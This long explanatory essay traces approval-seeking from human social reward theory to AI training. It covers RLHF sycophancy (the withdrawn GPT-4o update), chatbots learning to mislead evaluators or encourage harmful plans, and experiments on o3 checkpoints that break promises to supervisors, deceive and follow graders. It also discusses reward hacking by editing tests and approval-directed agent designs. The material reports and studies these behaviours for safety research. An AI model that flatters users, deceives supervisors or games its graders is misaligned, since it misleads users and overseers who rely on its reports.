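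Another objection is that if one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other. In Byrnes's experience they often don't. He suggests that the balance depends on when a person's circuit usually responds. Someone who barely reacts to people in the distance, but does react when they look at her, would mostly learn to want admiration. He proposes the reverse for many autistic people, who may react strongly to a voice across the room but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, and so learn to want admiration less than others do. The results on autism and reputation are mixed and give this proposal little support.

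Byrnes also predicts, without much confidence, that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this. He can fit his theory to very different people by assuming differences in arousal, attention and friendliness, so researchers would need to measure these separately to test it.

### Predictions that would separate the theories

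The useful tests for choosing between shard theory and Byrnes's theory involve an opinion that people know about but can't see or hear. Showing that smiles are rewarding wouldn't help, because a friend's smile triggers a reward in the shard theorists' own example. Shard theory's supporters have said that the best way to refute it is to attack its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement. That wouldn't help either, because Byrnes also assumes that the brain learns this way. The predictions below follow from the simplest version of each theory.

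| Test | If dread and desire of approval are only learned | If Approval Reward exists |
|---|---|---|
| People keep reading that someone they admire thinks well of their work, and nothing else ever follows | The praise gradually stops affecting what they do | It keeps some of its effect |
| A draw turns friendly strangers into opponents | An opponent's annoyance becomes pleasant slowly, as it comes to predict winning | It becomes pleasant as soon as the stranger feels like an enemy |
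| An imposing newcomer praises somebody | The praise matters little until the newcomer's opinion has had consequences | It matters at once, and more to people whose arousal rises more |
| Researchers silence the person signal in an animal | Habits that it learned from social rewards continue for a time | Thoughts of other animals stop being rewarding at once, while food remains so |

The first test resembles Colavita's 165 days of saccharin, but it is harder to run on adults. Praise has led to other rewards for decades of their lives, so a learned habit of valuing it might take years to fade. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by also teaching people to value a token, such as a gold star that buys snacks, and then continuing to give both praise and stars when neither led to other rewards. If Byrnes is right, the stars should lose their appeal but the praise should keep it.

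For the third test, researchers could track arousal by measuring pupil width, which responds to changes in arousal within about a second. A newcomer might also remind people of imposing teachers they have known, so it would be best to choose participants with different experiences of authority and compare how well those experiences and pupil width predict their reactions.

The fourth test cannot be run until someone finds the cells. Byrnes suggests starting with a circuit that is easier to identify, such as the one that responds to faces, then tracing its connections and studying the cells at the other end one group at a time. He also thinks that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain is only years away. With one, researchers could look for two groups of cells that inhibit each other and have opposite effects on how a mouse treats its companions.

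## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Psychologists have to infer which signals the brain treats as rewards, but engineers who train AI models choose the rewards and can compare them with the behavior that results. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

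### How a rating becomes a reward

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages of training. The company first trains the model to imitate good replies, written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

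People are too slow to rate every reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect a sample of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Often the raters choose between two replies, and the reward model learns to give the replies scores, s₁ and s₂, that fit the raters' choices:

chance that raters prefer the first reply = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

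If raters prefer a flattering reply to a blunt one 73 per cent of the time, the flattering reply scores about one point higher. The chatbot then gets that extra point whenever it flatters someone in a similar conversation, even though no person is rating it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: what the developers want, such as a correct answer; what a person in a hurry rates as correct; and the rating the reward model predicts that person would give. The hurried rating is a proxy for correctness, and the reward model's score is a proxy for the rating.

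The reward model, which is separate from the chatbot, represents the raters' judgement. Training changes the chatbot only in ways that raise the score the reward model gives it, and this doesn't require the chatbot to share the raters' judgement. It might come to judge replies as the raters do, but it might also learn to predict what they like, or just pick up phrases that tend to score well.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

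OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn model had praised people too much, and it had also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

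Invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest reply = 0.7 − 0.2w

flattering reply = 0.5 + 0.4w

When w is more than a third, the flattering reply gets the higher overall score, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher by the same margin as before.

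OpenAI called this an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. A flattering model could also pass the company's tests. The automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as we would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision.

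Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users reacted well. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but someone who has already tried the business plan is a better judge of the advice. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5, called a system card, describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

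### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues had already shown that training a model on a stand-in for human judgement can make people worse at judging its output. They used two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

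The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
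| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. Their arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and persuasive, and their faulty programs had become harder to read. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less. So the problem came from the mismatch between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement itself.

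In the programming experiment, no human ratings went into the model's reward. There were too few to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated the students, who usually checked a program with two or three easy tests. The simulation agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that others had trained to write faulty code in response to a trigger, but did little better than chance on their own model. Their model may have learned a more persuasive style without planning to mislead, or the method may have missed a plan that took a different form inside the model.

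### When the chatbot can see who is judging

A model in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the user also supplies the reward.

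The researchers started with a small model that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful plan. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

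The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in another, a chatbot that had been lying about failed bookings switched to a subtler way of avoiding complaints.

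This chatbot's behaviour depended on who was judging it, so it looks more like approval-seeking than flattering everyone would. But the users who rewarded bad advice had different background descriptions from the rest, and the result held even when those descriptions didn't call them gullible. The chatbot could have learned to treat any such difference as a cue without working out what the users would think. When allowed to reason in writing first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but Williams and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not reflect how it chose its reply.

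All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later found a milder bias by comparing the replies people preferred with those they rejected in several real datasets used to train chatbots. Among replies to requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred ones validated the user's feelings or views, against 33 per cent of the rejected ones. Preferred replies also avoided clear guidance slightly more often. These differences are small, but training can reinforce them repeatedly.

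### Saving face

Most early tests of sycophancy checked whether a chatbot would agree with a false statement. Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure flattery where there is no fact to get wrong. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that might challenge them. For example, when one user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to be broke in front of a girlfriend, GPT-4o replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

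Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on everyday requests for advice and compared their replies with people's. The models validated the user in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for people, and accepted the user's way of describing the situation in 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people.

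Some of this may be good manners, so the researchers also tested whether the models were consistent. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones where readers had sided with the writer. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both people that they were not at fault in 48 per cent of conflicts, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 22 per cent for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was the worst of the 11 at questioning unsupported assumptions, such as a user's belief that her partner doesn't care about her. It failed to question about 95 per cent of them.

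This kind of flattery can make people in a quarrel less willing to make up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either told them they were right or didn't. Those told they were right rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the study's three experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

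The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Either way, a company that trained a chatbot on these people's ratings would reward the replies that left them less willing to make amends.

### How much recent models flatter

Simple tests no longer detect sycophancy in many recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates at or near zero for models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 when tested with direct prompts, such as questions with a false premise. The sample was small, and the researchers concluded the test had become too easy.

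Chatbots still often flatter users in harder tests. *FIGS* (2026) measured how often eight models were sycophantic in conversations of several turns. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26 per cent of conversations, GPT-6-Astra in 27 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64 per cent. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's rate to 3 per cent and Gemini's to 7 per cent, but it also made both models colder when a user deserved support. Failures of that kind rose from 1 to 16 per cent for GPT-6-Astra and from about 6 to 42 per cent for Gemini.

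Results also depend on how researchers reach the model. Most use the interface for programmers, while the public uses a website or app, where the company adds its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models the same Reddit conflicts both ways. These are their overall rates for Cheng and colleagues' four kinds of face-saving:

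| Model | Public website | Programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

In 82 per cent of conflicts presented through the programmers' interface, DeepSeek told both sides that they were not at fault, compared with 43 per cent on the website. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the websites caused the differences.

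Two tests, one of agreement about facts and the other of face-saving, ranked the same models in opposite orders. A model can therefore refuse to give way on facts and still tell all its users that they behaved well. It is hard to say whether chatbots in general are improving. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no trend towards more sycophancy among 102 models from 17 companies, but every model gave users more reasons for what they were considering than against it.

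### A habit or a pursuit of approval?

OpenAI called the withdrawn model's replies "disingenuous", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "single-mindedly" pursuing people's approval. Both descriptions imply a reason for the flattery that none of these rates can establish.

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her poem, and it tells her that the poem is moving. Any of three processes could produce this reply. The chatbot may have a rewarded habit of praising poems, because praise scored well in training regardless of who had written them. It may instead have worked out that she hopes for praise and chosen its reply to please her. Or it may follow a standard of being kind to beginners, and would say the same if it knew she would never read the reply.

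A psychologist could stop the praise a child gets for a behaviour and see whether the behaviour fades. This test doesn't work on a chatbot, because it normally stops learning from rewards when its training ends. A user's thumbs-up changes the model only if the company uses it in later training. A flattering habit can therefore last for years without reward, and this doesn't show that the model has adopted a standard or is still trying to please anyone.

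When a chatbot tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right, its verdict depends on who is asking. It may be protecting the user's face, or it may tend to acquit whoever tells the story. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer seemed to be asking about herself. GPT-4o then validated both sides in 29 per cent of conflicts instead of 69 per cent, so its validation did depend on whether the user's own face was at stake. But its verdicts hardly changed, clearing both sides in 35 per cent of conflicts, compared with 40 per cent before. Most of those inconsistent verdicts may have come from one-sided stories and a general tendency not to blame people, unless the model inferred that the user was the person in the story.

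Another approach is to test whether a model abandons an answer it otherwise gets right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly twice, with the options in a different order the second time. The researchers then had a user state a wrong opinion in one condition and, in another, object without giving any opinion about the answer. If the model changes its answer equally often in both conditions, it may just be responding to being challenged. If it changes its answer only when the user states the wrong one, it is using the user's opinion, though it might still be repeating the last opinion in the conversation regardless of whether that pleases the user.

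To separate these motives, an experimenter has to change only what the evaluator approves of, just as psychologists studying children changed what an onlooker knew. The chatbot could learn that this woman gives a thumbs-down to praise and a thumbs-up to harsh reviews, and then mark her poem out of ten. A chatbot with a fixed habit would still give a high mark. One pursuing her approval would give a low mark even to an excellent poem. One with its own standard for poetry might be blunter but should give the same mark as before.

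Even a low mark could come from a more complicated habit if many users in training had rewarded harshness. The evaluator's taste should therefore be one the model is unlikely to have encountered before. It should also conflict with the user's request, because adapting to a user's wishes is often just good service. Researchers have run similar experiments on OpenAI's o3 by changing what the model believed about its grader.

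## OpenAI's o3 and beliefs about the grader

Suppose a company trains two models to repair faulty programs, and an automatic grader rewards any repair that passes ten tests. One model tries to make the program work, as its developers want, while the other tries to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as only working programs pass, the two models write much the same code and earn the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other and nobody can tell them apart by watching what they do. Giving them more kinds of program to repair doesn't help if the second model can still predict what the grader will reward.

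Their behaviour differs only when the developers want something different from what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, produced such conflicts by giving copies of a model false beliefs about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows those beliefs. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They applied the method to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers.

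Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles for points, which is reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model might notice that it could cheat on its tests but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward, even though it does what its developers wanted.

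### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest experiment would be to tell a model what its grader rewards and see whether it obeys, but the model might not believe the prompt, or it might realise that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of other alignment evaluations.

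The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, they had a model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. They then trained o3 to predict this text, which is how chatbots first learn from ordinary text. The documents described what the grader and others preferred, but never how AI models behaved, because o3 might have copied that behaviour.

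Most of the beliefs concerned programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a several-line for-loop or a one-line comprehension. Neither is more correct, so a model has little reason to choose one except habit or somebody else's taste.

Teaching a model one belief at a time didn't work. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes users share that taste.

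The solution was to train two copies on opposite conflicts. Copy A learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while copy B learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

If A uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and B in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. One that ignored both, or that used more comprehensions only because it had been reading about them, would have a gap near zero. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the model can no longer satisfy both the grader and users, so its choice shows which one it follows.

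### Fourteen coding tests

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning that was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against each other in pairs. They included the law as a comparison because there is little reason for a model to give it weight. Six pairs, three choices of style and two directions required 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

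On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, no matter which party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so o3 hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

The averages use log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 90 to 96 per cent counts as much as one from 50 to 73. In percentages, a style that the model already used nearly all the time could have shown only a small increase. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but small or uncertain on some longer exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

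Later checkpoints might remember the documents better, in which case a model that had always slightly favoured the grader would show a growing gap. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembered what each liked. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that none adequately explained the increase.

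### A promise to a supervisor

Preferring comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool. A supervisor will grant them only if the model promises never to use that tool, so the model can't finish the job without breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint first learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted tasks finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in roughly 300 attempts.

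| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's gap was nearly five times as large. A second task, in which the model had to falsify an official report to avoid bad consequences, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

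The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour, and the second copy kept its promise in 91 per cent of attempts. Someone who saw only that copy might have concluded that the model was trustworthy.

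At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whatever it believed about the grader. The individual percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often o3 would break promises in ordinary use. The gap between the two copies is more informative because both read about honesty, though the documents could still have affected the two checkpoints differently.

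The model's written reasoning sometimes explained its choice. In one example, a late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated lying as a serious failure, then reasoned that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It called its plan "explicit deception" and broke the promise without telling the supervisor. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

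### Checking the method on other models

Nobody knows what o3 was trying to do, so its results can't show whether the method works. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified all three. On three other evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

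They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Both were rewarded for passing tests on coding problems and learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average gap between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had been quicker to learn to seek reward.

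The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them shouldn't have changed how the models wrote lists. Learning to cheat on tests seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader's wishes in general. The 33 points came from a model OpenAI had released, before anyone trained it to cheat.

An attempt to repeat the o3 result on a different model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and found that the gap didn't grow. This was a project for a short course, and a failure to find reward-seeking is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. But their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run,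 and the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every run has the same effect.

Other models show signs of thinking about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained such signs in the model's internal activity, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. These results show that the model used what it knew about graders, but the experiments didn't put a grader's preferences in conflict with anyone else's.

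### Approval as an end or a means

The released version of o3 had safety training that the checkpoints lacked, so it may behave differently. Schoen, a co-author of the paper, argues that safety training is why Claude behaves better than such checkpoints in situations that look like traps. He expects earlier versions of Claude would act much like the o3 checkpoints if Anthropic let them hack rewards and gave them no further safety training.

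The gap also can't show why a model follows its grader. One model might want the grader's approval for its own sake. Another might want approval in order to avoid being changed by further training or to gain influence later. Both would break the promise when they believed the grader wanted the task finished. Reading a model's reasoning may not help. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted that its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

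Researchers might separate these motives by teaching two more copies that the grader still judged every answer, but that OpenAI deleted the scores without using them. A model that valued approval for its own sake should keep following the grader, while one trying to avoid being changed would have no reason to. The test would work only if the second kind of model believed that the scores were never used.

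### Why reward-seeking might spread

Graders often score what a model produces but not its reasoning. A way of reasoning can still become more common if it tends to come before successful answers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, describes training as a kind of selection. Patterns of thinking spread when they lead to behaviour that training reinforces, and patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage.

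*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the first part in a small simulation. The reward depended only on an action's quality, not on whether the action had a particular trait. The trait still spread when it was more common among good actions, and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no action had the trait, it couldn't spread.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how fast a behaviour spreads. In simplified form,

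change in log-odds per batch = c × g

Here g is how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and c is a constant that depends on how the developers train the model. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1 per cent of its attempts, and c × g is 0.01. It will do so half the time after about 460 batches, and 99 per cent of the time after about 920. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it would need about 690 batches to reach half. A small advantage can therefore make a rare habit dominant if the advantage lasts and training goes on long enough.

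Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common in training. Task variety may be one such pressure. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because when a way of thinking helps on many tasks, all of them can reinforce it.

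Suppose a model trains for 1,000 batches, divided equally among several kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gains 0.05 in log-odds from each batch of that kind. Reasoning about the grader gains only 0.01 per batch, but it gains that from every batch.

| Kinds of task | Total gain for each trick | Total gain for reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
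| 20 | 2.5 | 10 |

The trick spreads much faster than reasoning about the grader when there is one kind of task, but reasoning about the grader spreads much faster when there are 20. The numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that what the model learns about graders on one task transfers completely to the others.

*Physics of RL* explores a more elaborate version in simulations. Reward-seeking became more likely as the variety of tasks increased, and it needed more variety to become dominant if it was rarer at the start. The simulations assume that reasoning about reward improves performance on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as more direct skills. The essay describes several of its other simplifications as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that also thinks about its grader. It proposes testing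 the theory on models whose starting habits researchers can set.

Other strategies transfer too. One reader of the essay gave arithmetic as an example. Trying to do what the user wants is also useful on nearly every task, and it earns just as much reward as long as the grader rewards what users want. Variety in training should therefore favour both motives over narrow tricks. For training to favour reward-seeking over good intentions, graders would also have to reward the wrong thing sometimes, or the model would have to find graders easier to predict than people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could also produce motives close to reward-seeking that are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

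### Attempts to prevent it

Developers usually train against bad behaviour, but a reward-seeking model that loses reward for breaking a promise may learn only that this grader checks promises. In earlier experiments cited by Højmark and colleagues, Schoen and others trained models not to deceive or secretly work against their developers. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.

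A method called inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the reward. Suppose a grader accidentally rewards a model for editing its tests. If the instructions asked the model to fix the code honestly, training would reinforce disobeying them. If they told it to pass the tests by any means, editing the tests would be following instructions. Developers then remove this instruction when people use the model, hoping it won't cheat unless someone asks it to.

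Results are encouraging but mixed. In 2025 Nevan Wichers and colleagues reported that telling models to misbehave during training improved their behaviour in later tests. Daniel Tan and colleagues found that bringing out a trait in training could suppress it afterwards. But in 2026 Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide broad misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Højmark and colleagues conclude that inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy and that models can still behave undesirably in new situations. Better behaviour in tests is also weak evidence that a model isn't seeking reward, because a model that follows its grader would tend to do well in them too.

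Developers can also reward the qualities they want. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic situations. Gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model Redwood used, improved in areas it hadn't trained on and on general alignment tests. It was also less likely to misbehave when asked to play a bad character. Other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them, or because newer models had less room to improve.

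A model might become more truthful in this way because it had adopted a standard of truthfulness, or because it had learned that graders reward truthful answers. Researchers could test this by teaching copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, both before and after the training. If the model had adopted a standard, its honesty should depend less on those beliefs after the training than before it.

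*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a theoretical case for intervening earlier. Reward can strengthen only what a model tries, so developers might influence which motives are behind its early successes. In the repair example, they could try to ensure the model was thinking about the user's program when it first passed the tests. Turner similarly argues that children's values depend on what they were thinking about when they were praised.

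### A grader and a reputation

Like a person worried about their reputation, the late o3 checkpoint acted on a belief about what an evaluator approved of, without waiting for a reaction. The children with the hidden eraser did the same when they judged what the experimenter would see. In both cases, behaviour that looked fair or honest depended partly on beliefs about someone else's opinion.

But the grader in the documents was an automatic process for scoring code. It didn't admire or remember the model, and it couldn't later refuse to help it. The theory behind the exclusion experiment concerns lasting relationships, in which people can do all of these things, and participants felt more ashamed after hearing that their companions didn't want them. A model's score might affect its later behaviour through training, but it doesn't affect how other people treat the model, as a bad reputation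 would.

Someone concerned for their reputation would usually care what their supervisor and employer thought, and might worry about being found out. The late checkpoint tended to disregard the opinions of both. It broke a promise to a supervisor even when it had learned that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. It behaved more like a student who cares only about the mark scheme. The experiment also didn't measure anything like shame, such as attempts to apologise or make amends after a broken promise.

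It also didn't test the kind of approval Byrnes describes, where an admired person's values can make a secret deception unpleasant to think about. The grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs wouldn't have penalized the deception, so imagining its score would have given the model no reason to be honest. A model could follow its grader this closely whether or not training can also produce something like an imagined spectator.

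The same method could test more directly for a concern with reputation. Two copies of a model would both learn that the grader rewarded finishing the task. One would also learn that the supervisor remembered broken promises and told the people the model would work with later, while the other would learn that the supervisor forgot everything when the task ended. If the first copy kept more of its promises, the model would be giving some weight to its standing with people, even when that reduced its reward.

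## Proposals for AI that would not trick its evaluators

The late o3 checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed its grader would reward breaking it. A stricter grader might have stopped it, but a model that cares only about its score has a reason to deceive any grader it can fool. Several researchers have proposed AI systems that would care about people's approval, or follow their norms, without having a reason to deceive their graders.

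### What Hugh would say

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes one design, using an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before Arthur acts, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh seldom has to rate anything himself, because Arthur only needs to predict what Hugh would say. Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had hours to think, several assistants and a powerful computer, whereas the students who accepted faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes.

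An AI whose goal was to win at chess would play whichever move was most likely to win. Arthur would instead play the move that Hugh considered best, which could limit it to Hugh's level of play. To avoid this limit, Christiano suggests applying Hugh's judgement to much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to explore next. Billions of sensible small steps could add up to better chess than Hugh can play.

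Christiano expects mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in an AI's goals. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and somebody would soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem, because people who found it might change the goal.

Arthur's choices still depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and going the long way round has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano proposes that Hugh penalise a disastrous mistake far more than excessive caution. If driving onto a collapsing bridge gets −100 and an unnecessary detour gets 0.9, the expected ratings are about −0.01 for the bridge and 0.90 for the detour,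 so Arthur takes the detour.

### Judging the outcome or the plan

An AI that wants good future evaluations has a reason to manipulate its evaluator. If it could brainwash Hugh into loving everything it did, he would give it perfect ratings. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls this the "hard problem of wireheading". In the easy version, an AI tampers with its own reward signal. It has no reason to do that if it judges each plan by its current goals, because tampering wouldn't achieve them.

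Approval-directed agents apply the same solution to a person's standards. They rate each action by what that person, Hugh, would think of it as he is today. A plan to brainwash Hugh gets a low rating because it would horrify him now, even if he would be delighted afterwards.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes borrows the name Hugh for the honest man Alex admires. Alex rejects a plan to trick Hugh because the Hugh he imagines already knows about it and is appalled.

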